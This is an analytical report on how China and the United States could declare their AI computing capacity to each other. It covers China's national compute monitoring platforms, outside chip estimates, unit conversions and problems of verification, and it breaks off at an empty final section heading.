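# Compute declarations by China and the United States: state monitoring, private ownership and what each side could prove

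## What a compute declaration is, and who holds the compute

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement, to another state or to an international body, of the computing capacity it holds for artificial intelligence. It covers where the machines are, who owns them and what they do. Arms control has relied on similar statements for missiles, chemical plants and nuclear material, but for AI the idea is still a proposal. The United States and China have exchanged no such statement. Any agreement between them to limit or report computing power would have to begin with one, because without a starting figure neither side can promise to stay under a ceiling or check the other's promise.

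China runs a state monitoring platform that collects data from the computing centres connected to its national network. In the United States, a handful of companies own most of the machines and no comprehensive federal register lists them, though company accounts, building permits and press reports reveal a good deal about them. China's monitoring would not necessarily make its declaration more believable, because a government can know a great deal about its own data centres and still be unable to convince anyone else.

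### Compute and its units

In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of the compute that matters here is in specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. Chips suit an agreement better than software does because few companies design the leading ones, they draw a lot of electricity, and an inspector can count them. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

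Engineers measure a chip's speed in arithmetic operations per second. A PFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second and an EFLOPS is 10^18. A figure in either unit means little without the number format, because a chip works faster on shorter numbers. The usual ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16-bit numbers (commonly in the FP16 format) or 8-bit ones. Nvidia rates its H100, the field's standard yardstick, at about one PFLOPS in FP16 and about two in 8-bit formats. A hall with 10,000 H100s can therefore be correctly described as having about 10 EFLOPS in FP16 or about 20 in 8-bit formats. Chinese officials report AI-oriented capacity, which they call intelligent computing, at FP16.

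Researchers convert different chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add them together. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of the world's AI chips, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip does not support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. These figures come from chip specifications, but how much of the peak speed a customer gets depends on memory, networking and software, so two stocks of equal size in H100-equivalents may differ considerably in what they can train.

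Electric power is a rougher measure, but outsiders can often find it out. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, cooling and the rest of the building also use electricity. A 100-megawatt site therefore has about 50 megawatts of chips, or some 70,000 H100s at 700 watts each. If the same site were filled with a newer model, it would hold fewer chips but have more computing capacity. Outsiders can therefore use power to show that a declared figure is impossible, but not that it is correct.

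### What a declaration would list

The simplest declaration would be a table listing each data centre above an agreed size, with its site, owner, type and number of chips, power supply and use. Each column would need a rule for what to enter, and the problems Epoch AI has had in building its public dataset suggest where negotiators would get stuck.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so neither developer would appear much in a table of owners built on the same rule. Some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, while others belong entirely to one company and serve as collateral for its debts.

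How the chips are used is even harder to declare. The largest American companies rent chips to customers, train their own models, and run products such as search and advertising on the same kind of hardware. Epoch AI calls the ranking of these uses by size "quite unclear". A chip's use can also change within a day, so a declaration of use might be out of date the same day it is made.

Declaring compute by territory would also give different totals from declaring it by ownership, for both countries. American companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent chips in other countries, known as remote access. Timing makes a smaller difference, but the parties would still need to agree on when a chip starts to count. Chip makers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and weeks or months may pass before the chips are running in a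 data centre.

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that it should include. Suppose a state declares three sites with 10,000 chips each, and inspectors count 10,000 at every site. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state also has an undeclared fourth site with 20,000 chips. Visits to the declared sites can test correctness but won't reveal the fourth site, so inspectors need other evidence to test completeness. If chip makers' records show that 50,000 chips entered the country, inspectors know that 20,000 are unaccounted for, even if they don't yet know where those chips are. This check misses smuggled chips, which don't appear in those records.

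Every historical and current case in the chapters that follow can be put to the same four questions:

1. Does the government know what exists? It may keep a register, meaning a list that names each facility or chip holder above a threshold, or it may learn of a new data centre from the newspapers.
2. Can it compel the truth? Companies and local officials may have reasons to hide capacity or to exaggerate it, and a register that nobody audits collects whatever they choose to enter.
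3. Can an outsider check the statement? A rival can use satellites and other tools that do not require entering the country, which arms controllers call national technical means. It can read company accounts and trade data. It may also win the right to inspect, usually under managed access, a set of rules that let the host shield its secrets while the inspectors see enough to judge compliance.
4. What does the declaring side lose by making it? The price may be a list of targets, commercial secrets, evidence of how it got round another country's sanctions, or an admission of weakness.

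A government can be good at tracking compute but poor at proving its declaration to a rival, or the reverse. Even with a perfect register of compute, it has to persuade the rival that it has handed over the whole register. If it has no such register, the rival may already know most of what it would declare.

### Who owns the chips

At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, measured in H100-equivalents, but does not cover every owner.

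Google held the most compute by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Google's own TPU chips accounted for almost 4 million of those, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. So even for the best-documented kind of owner, an outside estimate of one chip family can be off by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

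Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's stock at the same date, measured in the same unit. That was less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned, and the share had been falling. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, the stock is about 20 million and the Chinese part about 1 million, though these estimates come from dividing rounded figures. Epoch AI gives no confidence interval for the Chinese share. Its notes explain that it omits intervals for figures without a probabilistic model, so the omission doesn't mean the figure is precise.

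The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI gives no figure for the rented compute. For smuggling, it cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist, with significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024, and reports that at least tens of thousands more followed in 2025. Adding 200,000 H100s to the Chinese total would raise China's share from about 5% to about 6%. That would change the overall balance little, but it could matter a great deal to an agreement, because 200,000 undeclared chips would be a very large hidden stock.

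During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may not match performance in practice. A Chinese declaration in H100-equivalents could therefore be based on an accurate chip count and still overstate how much computing the country can do.

None of these figures measures how much compute is located in the United States or China. The 71% includes compute that American companies own in other countries, and Epoch AI does not yet break down the world's stock by location. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China. The difference between what a country's companies own and what is on its territory is likely to be larger for the United States, because American hyperscalers commonly build overseas.

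China and the United States differ in who collects data on compute, but describing this as central planning against private enterprise oversimplifies it. Chinese companies own much of China's compute, and Epoch AI warns that its "China" category does not mean government ownership. Beijing, like Washington, would have to gather a good part of its declaration from firms with their own interests. Federal law gives Washington powers to compel reports from industry, and it has tried to use them on AI. The US government can also act quickly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the government sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to two of its models, and the company withdrew the public one from general release.

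The two countries differ more sharply in what outsiders can see. Epoch AI can estimate Google's chips separately from Microsoft's with the help of company disclosures, earnings commentary and analysts' reports, but it groups all buyers in mainland China together and leaves the breakdown by customer for later work. The United States therefore starts ahead on the third question without having declared anything.

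### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

Nobody has reported a proposal for a compute declaration, in which China or the United States would disclose its chips or data centres. In public, officials of the two countries have talked about AI incidents, model testing and human control over weapons.

The present talks date from May 2026, when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing and the two governments agreed in principle to hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's economic chief, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in New York. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was established and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two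 presidents endorsed the dialogue and the notification system in Washington a few days later. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, describes the September terms as a channel for AI incidents and an exchange on the technology's risks and benefits.

Chips are absent from that description, but it is not clear that the governments formally agreed to exclude them. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, out of the dialogue. They wanted an exchange of technical practice, with no bargaining and nothing resembling arms control. They were arguing against people who hoped for more, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.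 A compute declaration fits McGuire's aims better. In principle, each country could also publish its figures for its own reasons, in parallel and without a bargain, which is the form of cooperation MacCarthy and Schonander prefer. But a government that gets nothing in return has little reason to accept the drawbacks of disclosure.

An incident channel requires much less. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that it needs no strategic trust beforehand, only an acknowledgement that both sides are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, noted that the plan had no role for private companies. Two governments could perhaps run an alert line without these companies, but they would need the firms that own American compute in order to declare it.

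Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, alongside the direct channel for serious incidents. Its account of the speech does not mention compute declarations.

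Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent capacity. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

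Back at the White House on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had previously resisted such rules. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could eventually cover reporting on compute, but nothing published so far suggests that they do. The new limits on rented chips also give Chinese companies another reason not to disclose the capacity they use abroad.

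The dialogue's next round was due on November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

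## China's national computing network as a state register

If China and the United States ever negotiate over compute, Chinese negotiators could start from records that Beijing already keeps for its own purposes. China is building a "national integrated computing network", which links data centres across the country so that a company in the crowded east can rent machines in the west, where power is cheaper. Officials need to know which machines belong to the network in order to run it, so they keep a register. The register seems to be most detailed on capacity that owners want to rent out, but negotiators of an AI agreement would care at least as much about the large clusters on which companies train their own models.

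### Two agencies and three systems

The National Data Administration (NDA), an agency under China's economic planners, runs the main monitoring platform. The platform covered 1,129 computing facilities, according to the NDA's annual report for 2025, as summarised in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By the end of March 2026 it had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS of a national total of 1.88 million, or about 72%, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, citing Chinese state television, reported that the platform was still in trial operation in August.

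The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, oversees two other systems. One is the China Computing Power Platform, which collects data from provincial platforms. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that ten provinces had joined by August 2025, with targets of 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. The ten did not include Guangdong, one of the biggest users of compute, or Inner Mongolia, which had about a seventh of the country's compute by May 2026, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*.

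MIIT's other system is an interconnection platform where customers can find and rent machines from different suppliers. It had gathered 362 EFLOPS of computing capacity by the end of September 2026, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展*, a report from an industry conference in Wuhan. That was about 14% of the national total of 2,592 EFLOPS.

These figures can't be added together, because the same data centre may appear in more than one system. In June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator jointly called for suppliers to two local platforms, one for monitoring and dispatch and the other for interconnection.

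The two agencies run separate systems but publish the same national total. 中評社's *中國智能算力規模達1882EFLOPS*, a Hong Kong news agency report, cites an MIIT vice-minister's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March, which matches the 1.88 million PFLOPS that CGTN reported a week later. The match is weak confirmation, because one agency may have used the other's count. It does show that the total includes about 510,000 PFLOPS that the NDA's platform was not monitoring. That part must have come from other records, probably surveys and registration forms. Judging the reliability of the whole total requires outside counts.

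### From one data centre to the national figure

Local officials normally hear of a new data centre before construction starts, because companies have to file investment projects with them or seek their approval. But a filing describes a plan, and the AI chips may arrive years later or never. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) mentions a data centre project in Langfang, near Beijing, with a planned investment of 26.2 billion yuan, of which the first phase accounts for 3 billion. Officials who counted the whole project from its filing would record almost nine times the investment of the first phase.

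The site is likely to be in one of eight regions designated as national computing hubs. The government has steered data centres towards these hubs since 2022 under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. CGTN reported in March 2026 that the hubs held more than 80% of the country's AI-oriented capacity. This concentration makes the site easier for the state to find, and would help a foreign inspector too. However, each hub covers a whole region, and the remaining capacity, up to about 370,000 PFLOPS, is spread over the rest of the country.

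Once the data centre is running, the company has to enter it in a register. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), a notice from Shanghai's economic commission, told companies to record every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks in MIIT's online registration system, as part of a national survey that MIIT had ordered. A standard rack is 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold was 250 kilowatts, enough for roughly 180 H100s by Epoch AI's rule of thumb for power. The company's 2,000 chips would be well above the threshold, as would any cluster that an AI agreement is likely to cover.

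If the data centre also joins a city platform, its software may report every day. The most detailed public example is Xiamen's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a technical manual for the computing platform of a city in Fujian province. Each computing centre sends the platform a daily file with the following data:

- every AI chip card, with an ID, the server that holds it, its brand, its model and its rated speed;
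- every customer, with its official registration number and industry;
- the capacity each customer rents, split into Chinese chips and Nvidia chips;
- 24 hourly readings for each customer of how busy the chips, memory and network were.

Contracts go through a separate channel, with the documents attached.

These data would fill most columns of a compute declaration, including some that Beijing might prefer to leave blank. For example, an American negotiator would learn from the Nvidia figures which Chinese companies use Nvidia chips and how many.

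The hourly readings presumably come from machine logs, but operators supply the rated speed of each card themselves. The manual calls for the top value if the manufacturer gives a range, and does not specify a number format. Its sample data list the same Huawei card, the Atlas 300T Pro, at 280 in one place and 300 in another. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how two honest operators could report different totals for identical hardware. The term "usage rate" is also misleading, because in one part of the manual it means the share of capacity that customers have rented. A centre that has rented out half its chips reports 50%, even if all of them are idle.

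The software encrypts and signs each file. A valid signature shows that the sender had the centre's key and that nobody altered the file on the way, but it can't show that the chips exist. The manual's definition of a card ID also doesn't tie it to the manufacturer's serial number, so an inspector might be unable to match the chips in a server to the entries.

Xiamen's manual applies to one city, and the national platforms may receive much less detail. MIIT's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the ministry's plan for its interconnection system, describes how data travel from a supplier to the centre:

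1. The supplier registers with a regional service centre and receives a unique identifier.
2. The supplier files with the national node, and the identifier goes into a regional database.
3. The supplier connects its machines to the regional system through a standard interface.
4. The regional system collects monitoring data and sends them to the national node.

Companies build the parts of the regional system that serve customers, while the local telecoms regulator builds the parts that manage identifiers and monitor operations. Economic Information Daily reported that the government had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, and UDN reported that the system had issued 11.98 million identifiers by the end of that month. The 362 EFLOPS averages about 0.03 PFLOPS per identifier, or 3% of an H100, so the identifiers can't be a count of advanced AI chips.

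### Why companies report

The Shanghai data bureau's *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (June 2026) relied mainly on incentives. It invited companies to apply as "ecosystem partners", in principle for at least a year. Suppliers had to promise to connect to the platform and report the type and scale of their computing resources. In return, the city offered introductions to customers, recommendations and, depending on results, policy support or money. Applicants were responsible for the truth of their documents, and officials planned to have experts review the applications.

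Suppliers therefore had to report in order to join, but the notice placed no duty on those that stayed out. A company with spare capacity has good reason to join, but one that uses all its chips to train its own models gains little from introductions to customers and would be showing officials how much compute it has. A supplier looking for customers or subsidies may also want to overstate its capacity.

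MIIT's *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025), the action plan behind the interconnection system, aims to connect the "public computing" of the leading companies by 2026 and practically all public computing by 2028. The term seems to mean capacity that outside customers can use. Xiamen's manual likewise has operators label every pool of machines "public". If so, the system could meet all its targets and still miss a private training cluster.

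MIIT's survey comes closer to a general duty, since the Shanghai notice covered every centre above the threshold, whether or not it rented out capacity. The notice names no penalty for failing to register, though other rules may provide one. China's Statistics Law is stricter. The NDA's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a national survey of data resources, quotes the law as requiring respondents to report truthfully, accurately, completely and on time, and forbidding them to refuse. That survey covers data rather than chips, so it doesn't establish that companies have the same duty to report compute.

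The same law could also hinder a declaration. It forbids anyone to pass on survey data that identify a respondent, or to use them for anything but statistics. If Beijing had collected its compute figures under this law, it could publish totals, but it would need new legal authority or a fresh round of reporting before it gave a foreign government a list of sites. Its campaign against cryptocurrency mining offers better evidence of how far it can compel unwilling owners to report.

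### Construction is outrunning the monitoring

The NDA's platform has grown since March 2026, but more slowly than China's computing capacity. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a business news report of 28 August, put monitored capacity at 1.45 million PFLOPS. That was 80,000 more than five months earlier, while the national total rose by about 300,000 in three months, to 2.185 million at the end of June. The platform therefore covered at most about 66% of national capacity, down from 72% in March, and capacity outside it grew from about 510,000 PFLOPS to at least 735,000.

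This may just be a delay, if new data centres take some months to connect. It would be more serious if the owners of the newest clusters were choosing not to connect them. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the answer would matter a great deal to a foreign government, because the newest clusters probably contain the best chips.

MIIT is more confident in its public statements than in its own description of the problem. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) reports that the organisers of an industry conference in September 2026 announced unified monitoring of the whole country through the China Computing Power Platform. The article says the platform now makes it possible to establish how much compute China has. But it also lists unclear baseline figures and lagging monitoring among the problems of recent years, and says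 the work of connecting all 31 provinces is still under way. The announcement seems to mean that a national system exists, not that it already covers everything.

### Monitoring and allocation

The state monitors most of China's AI compute, but the NDA's report for 2025 suggests that planners do not decide who uses most of it. The report counted only 110,000 PFLOPS as schedulable, meaning that the platform could direct computing jobs to those machines. That was about 7% of the 1.59 million PFLOPS then in the country, and the platform could at most monitor the rest.

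Officials don't necessarily ration even the schedulable capacity. MIIT's platform includes a "computing supermarket", which looks more like an online marketplace than a planning office. By September 2026, more than 200 suppliers offered over 2,000 products there, and more than 10,000 companies had registered as users. Much of the investment comes from outside the state budget. HK01 quotes an official of the State Information Center, a government research body, who expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the network between 2026 and 2030, most of it from what Chinese officials call "social" capital.

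Even when it doesn't assign computing jobs, the state still strongly influences where data centres go and who can afford to use them. According to Global Times, computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai. Hubei province gives users vouchers towards the cost of compute. Economic Information Daily reports that the Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan in finance and support at least 100 major AI computing centres.

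The 7% figure is for the end of 2025, and the share may have risen since. More than 20 companies that dispatch computing jobs joined the NDA's platform in August 2026. But at the end of 2025, planners were not allocating most Chinese compute through this platform. If Beijing promised to limit how Chinese companies use their chips, it would have to give the companies orders and check that they obeyed, because it could not impose the limits by changing settings on the platform.

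### Common standards are still in draft

A national register needs every operator to measure the same thing in the same way. In January 2026 China began 12 national standards projects for the computing network. A national technical committee on data manages all 12. SESEC, which follows Chinese standard-setting on behalf of European industry, lists them by number and title in *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026).

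Four of the projects are directly relevant to a declaration. One sets requirements for the monitoring interface, which could determine which fields a data centre must send. Another gives guidelines for monitoring and dispatch platforms. The other two cover how to measure computing power, one along with efficiency and the other along with billing. A good measurement standard would specify the number format and resolve cases such as the one in Xiamen's manual, which gives two speeds for the same card. The remaining projects cover subjects such as data transmission, security and the share of green electricity.

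In April 2026 more than 60 experts and company representatives met in Beijing to review drafts of two of the standards, on pooling AI computing resources and connecting them to the network. All 12 project numbers contain the letter Z, which in the Chinese system marks a guidance document rather than a mandatory standard. Regulators can still make compliance a condition of joining a platform or winning a contract, and SESEC expects European companies to need to comply for market access. The monitoring platform was reporting national totals before these standards existed, so some of the underlying figures probably follow different local conventions.

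### What Beijing could hand over

Beijing could probably produce a basic declaration within a few weeks. It has national totals and knows how capacity is divided among the hubs. It also has records of the 1,129 facilities that the NDA monitored in 2025 and of the centres that companies entered in MIIT's registration system. Shanghai gave its companies one week, from 6 to 13 January 2025, to update their entries, so a quick update is realistic. In cities with reporting as detailed as Xiamen's, officials could add chip models and hourly use.

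Other parts would take longer, since officials would first have to collect or reconcile the data:

- a site-by-site account of the capacity outside the NDA's platform, at least 735,000 PFLOPS by late August 2026;
- clusters that companies built for their own use and never offered to customers, if the existing surveys missed them;
- chip models and speeds on one national definition;
- a single list of facilities, after officials have matched the NDA's records with MIIT's and removed duplicates;
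- capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A domestic network has no obvious way to track computing capacity rented abroad. UDN's *陸拚資料中心建設、赴歐搶算力*, a report from November 2026, cites CNBC as saying that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, was seeking access to advanced Nvidia chips in European data centres. In July, the White House had accused the company of using such chips remotely in an East Asian country. To declare this capacity, Beijing would have to ask the companies, which would have strong reasons to disclose as little as possible. The network is also unlikely to cover military and classified sites. The armed forces may know exactly what they have, but they are unlikely to enter it in a system built partly to sell computing time.

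A foreign government would also have little reason to believe the register without checking it. Chinese agencies run the platforms, and Chinese companies supply the data, often with a commercial interest in the result. The government could give American negotiators an edited copy, and they would have nothing to compare it with because outsiders see only the totals. The two agencies' lists are not independent checks, since both agencies answer to the same government, but discrepancies between the lists could help an inspector who was allowed to see both.

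The monitoring archive might be more persuasive than the list itself. MIIT's platform has accumulated billions of records, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. If these include hourly readings like Xiamen's, a false entry would require months of invented readings that matched customers' contracts and the site's electricity bills. Inspectors could choose a few sites at random, count the chips and compare the readings with the power company's records. These checks would be a good test of whether the entries are correct. They would be much less useful for finding missing sites, because deleting a whole data centre from the archive is far easier than inventing one, and the remaining records would still agree with each other.

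## China's published compute total, tested against outside counts

Outsiders can't inspect China's register of computing centres, but they can check whether the national totals Beijing publishes are consistent with each other and with what researchers know about the AI chips China has bought, made and smuggled in. The total for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, is close to what one would expect from an outside count. But the outside count is too imprecise to prove much, and new chips alone probably don't explain the steep rise in the official total just before that date.

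### The official series

In June 2024 the industry ministry, MIIT, put China's total computing capacity, for AI and all other uses, at 246 EFLOPS. By the end of the year its total was 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Three months later the ministry's figure for intelligent computing alone was 748 EFLOPS, according to *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) in People's Posts and Telecommunications News.

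China can't have multiplied its AI capacity by eight in one quarter, so MIIT probably switched from measuring it in 32-bit arithmetic to FP16. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 0.07 PFLOPS in 32-bit and 0.99 in FP16, so the switch would raise the reported capacity of the same H100s almost 15-fold. Other chips gain less. The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur had already put China's intelligent computing capacity at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, as the journalist 谷 reported in February 2025. That is eight times MIIT's figure for the end of 2024 and close to MIIT's next figure.

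Officials don't seem to have converted all their figures to the new format at once. The ministry described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of all computing in the country, which implies a total of about 2,140 EFLOPS, with about 1,390 outside AI. In November 2026 the head of the NDA put the total at more than 3,100 EFLOPS, according to Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. Intelligent computing made up 2,592 of that, leaving roughly 500 for everything else. If both sets of figures used the same format, non-AI capacity would have shrunk by nearly two thirds during a building boom. More likely, officials calculated the 35% share in the old format and the 748 EFLOPS in the new one.

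The later figures look more uniform. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gives the ministry's figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, which Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), a consultancy article, labels as FP16. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) gives MIIT's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and the NDA's annual report for 2025 gives the same number, also in FP16. Three more ministry figures, for 2026, appear in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) and 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) gives the target for 2030.

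| Date | EFLOPS | What the figure covers | Agency | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 246 | All computing | MIIT | Probably 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | 280, of which 90 intelligent | All computing | MIIT | Probably 32-bit |
| First quarter of 2025 | 748 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | Probably FP16 |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | MIIT and NDA | FP16 |
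| March 2026 | 1,882 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | Probably FP16 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | Probably FP16 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | Probably FP16 |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | Intelligent computing | MIIT | Probably FP16 |

Capacity would have to grow by about 37% a year to reach the target by the end of 2030. It grew by 146% in the year to September 2026, so the target isn't demanding if the recent figures are right.

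Even official Chinese figures don't always match. The director of the National Institute of Data Development put intelligent computing at 2.4 million PFLOPS at the end of June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), while MIIT's figure for the same date was 2.185 million. The difference of 215,000 PFLOPS equals about 217,000 H100s, which is a very large gap to leave unexplained in a formal declaration.

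The category of intelligent computing leaves some room for judgement. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, divides computing into general, intelligent and supercomputing in its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). If officials reclassified a machine from general to intelligent, the AI total would rise even if nobody had installed new hardware.

### From PFLOPS to chips

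Comparing the official total with outside counts requires converting it into H100-equivalents. The NDA's figure for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million PFLOPS at FP16. One H100 does about 0.99 PFLOPS in that format, so China's declared stock was equal to about 1.6 million H100s.

The 0.99 figure is the chip's "dense" speed. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, which the chip can reach only if half the numbers in certain blocks are zeros that it can skip. If every computing centre had entered the sparse speed of its chips, the true stock would be only 0.8 million H100-equivalents. It's unlikely that all of them did, but Xiamen's manual, for one, doesn't specify which speed operators should enter.

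The most detailed outside count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It follows Epoch AI in comparing chips by their 8-bit speeds. If a chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, as the H100 does, it equals the same number of H100s in both formats.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
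| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million |
| Used remotely, abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60 to 1.80 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

This supply-side count adds up the chips China could have obtained by each route. The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because the foreign sellers are listed companies that publish accounts. Almost half of the legal total comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export controls. Each H20 has only about 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the domestic category, with about 1.25 million chips. ChinaTalk could take many of the Chinese makers' numbers from company reports, but it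 is less sure that the chips perform as specified.

Estimating smuggled and rented chips requires a different method. ChinaTalk gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and took the median result. The answer depends heavily on the ranges chosen. After news of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. For rented compute, it started with known clusters, including one in Johor, Malaysia, that links the Chinese company ByteDance with Oracle, and applied a multiplier to account for clusters nobody has found.

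Nick Corvino used ChinaTalk's other method, which is based on demand. He estimated how much computing China would need to train its AI models and serve their users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two researchers worked separately and compared notes only at the end. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

### How much the agreement proves

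Excluding chips abroad, ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with the official 1.6 million. ChinaTalk doesn't use the official total in its calculation, so the match makes a gross exaggeration unlikely. If Beijing had inflated its total tenfold, for example, the real stock would be 160,000 H100-equivalents, less than ChinaTalk attributes to Huawei's 910C chips alone.

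A smaller exaggeration could easily go unnoticed. The low ends of the three ranges for chips in China add up to 1.15 million, and the high ends to 3.0 million. That span is wider than a proper 90% range for the sum, since the estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. Even so, an official figure of 1,200 or 2,500 EFLOPS would have looked about as reasonable as 1,590.

The two counts also may not cover the same machines. A company with smuggled chips may prefer not to report them. If the official total includes no smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's comparable estimate falls to 1.37 million, and the official figure is about 17% too high instead of 12% too low. ChinaTalk also leaves out chips from some small Chinese makers and graphics processors older than the A100 of 2020, which Chinese data centres might register. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out, for instance if the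 state missed private clusters but counted old or broken chips at full speed.

The comparison also depends on the date. Several of ChinaTalk's figures for smaller Chinese makers stop in mid-2025, when the official total equalled 0.8 million H100s. By March 2026, just before ChinaTalk published, the official total equalled 1.9 million. With the total rising that fast, we can't tell from a single count which official figure it supports.

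Corvino's demand-side result supports the estimate of 2.8 million for everything Chinese companies use. It doesn't show how much of that is on Chinese territory, because the companies can meet their demand with chips in China or abroad.

Even a correct total would not show how useful the chips are. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has about 300,000 of the newest chips, closely linked in a few large data centres. The other has perhaps 50,000 of them and makes up the difference with many weaker chips.

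### The doubling in late 2025

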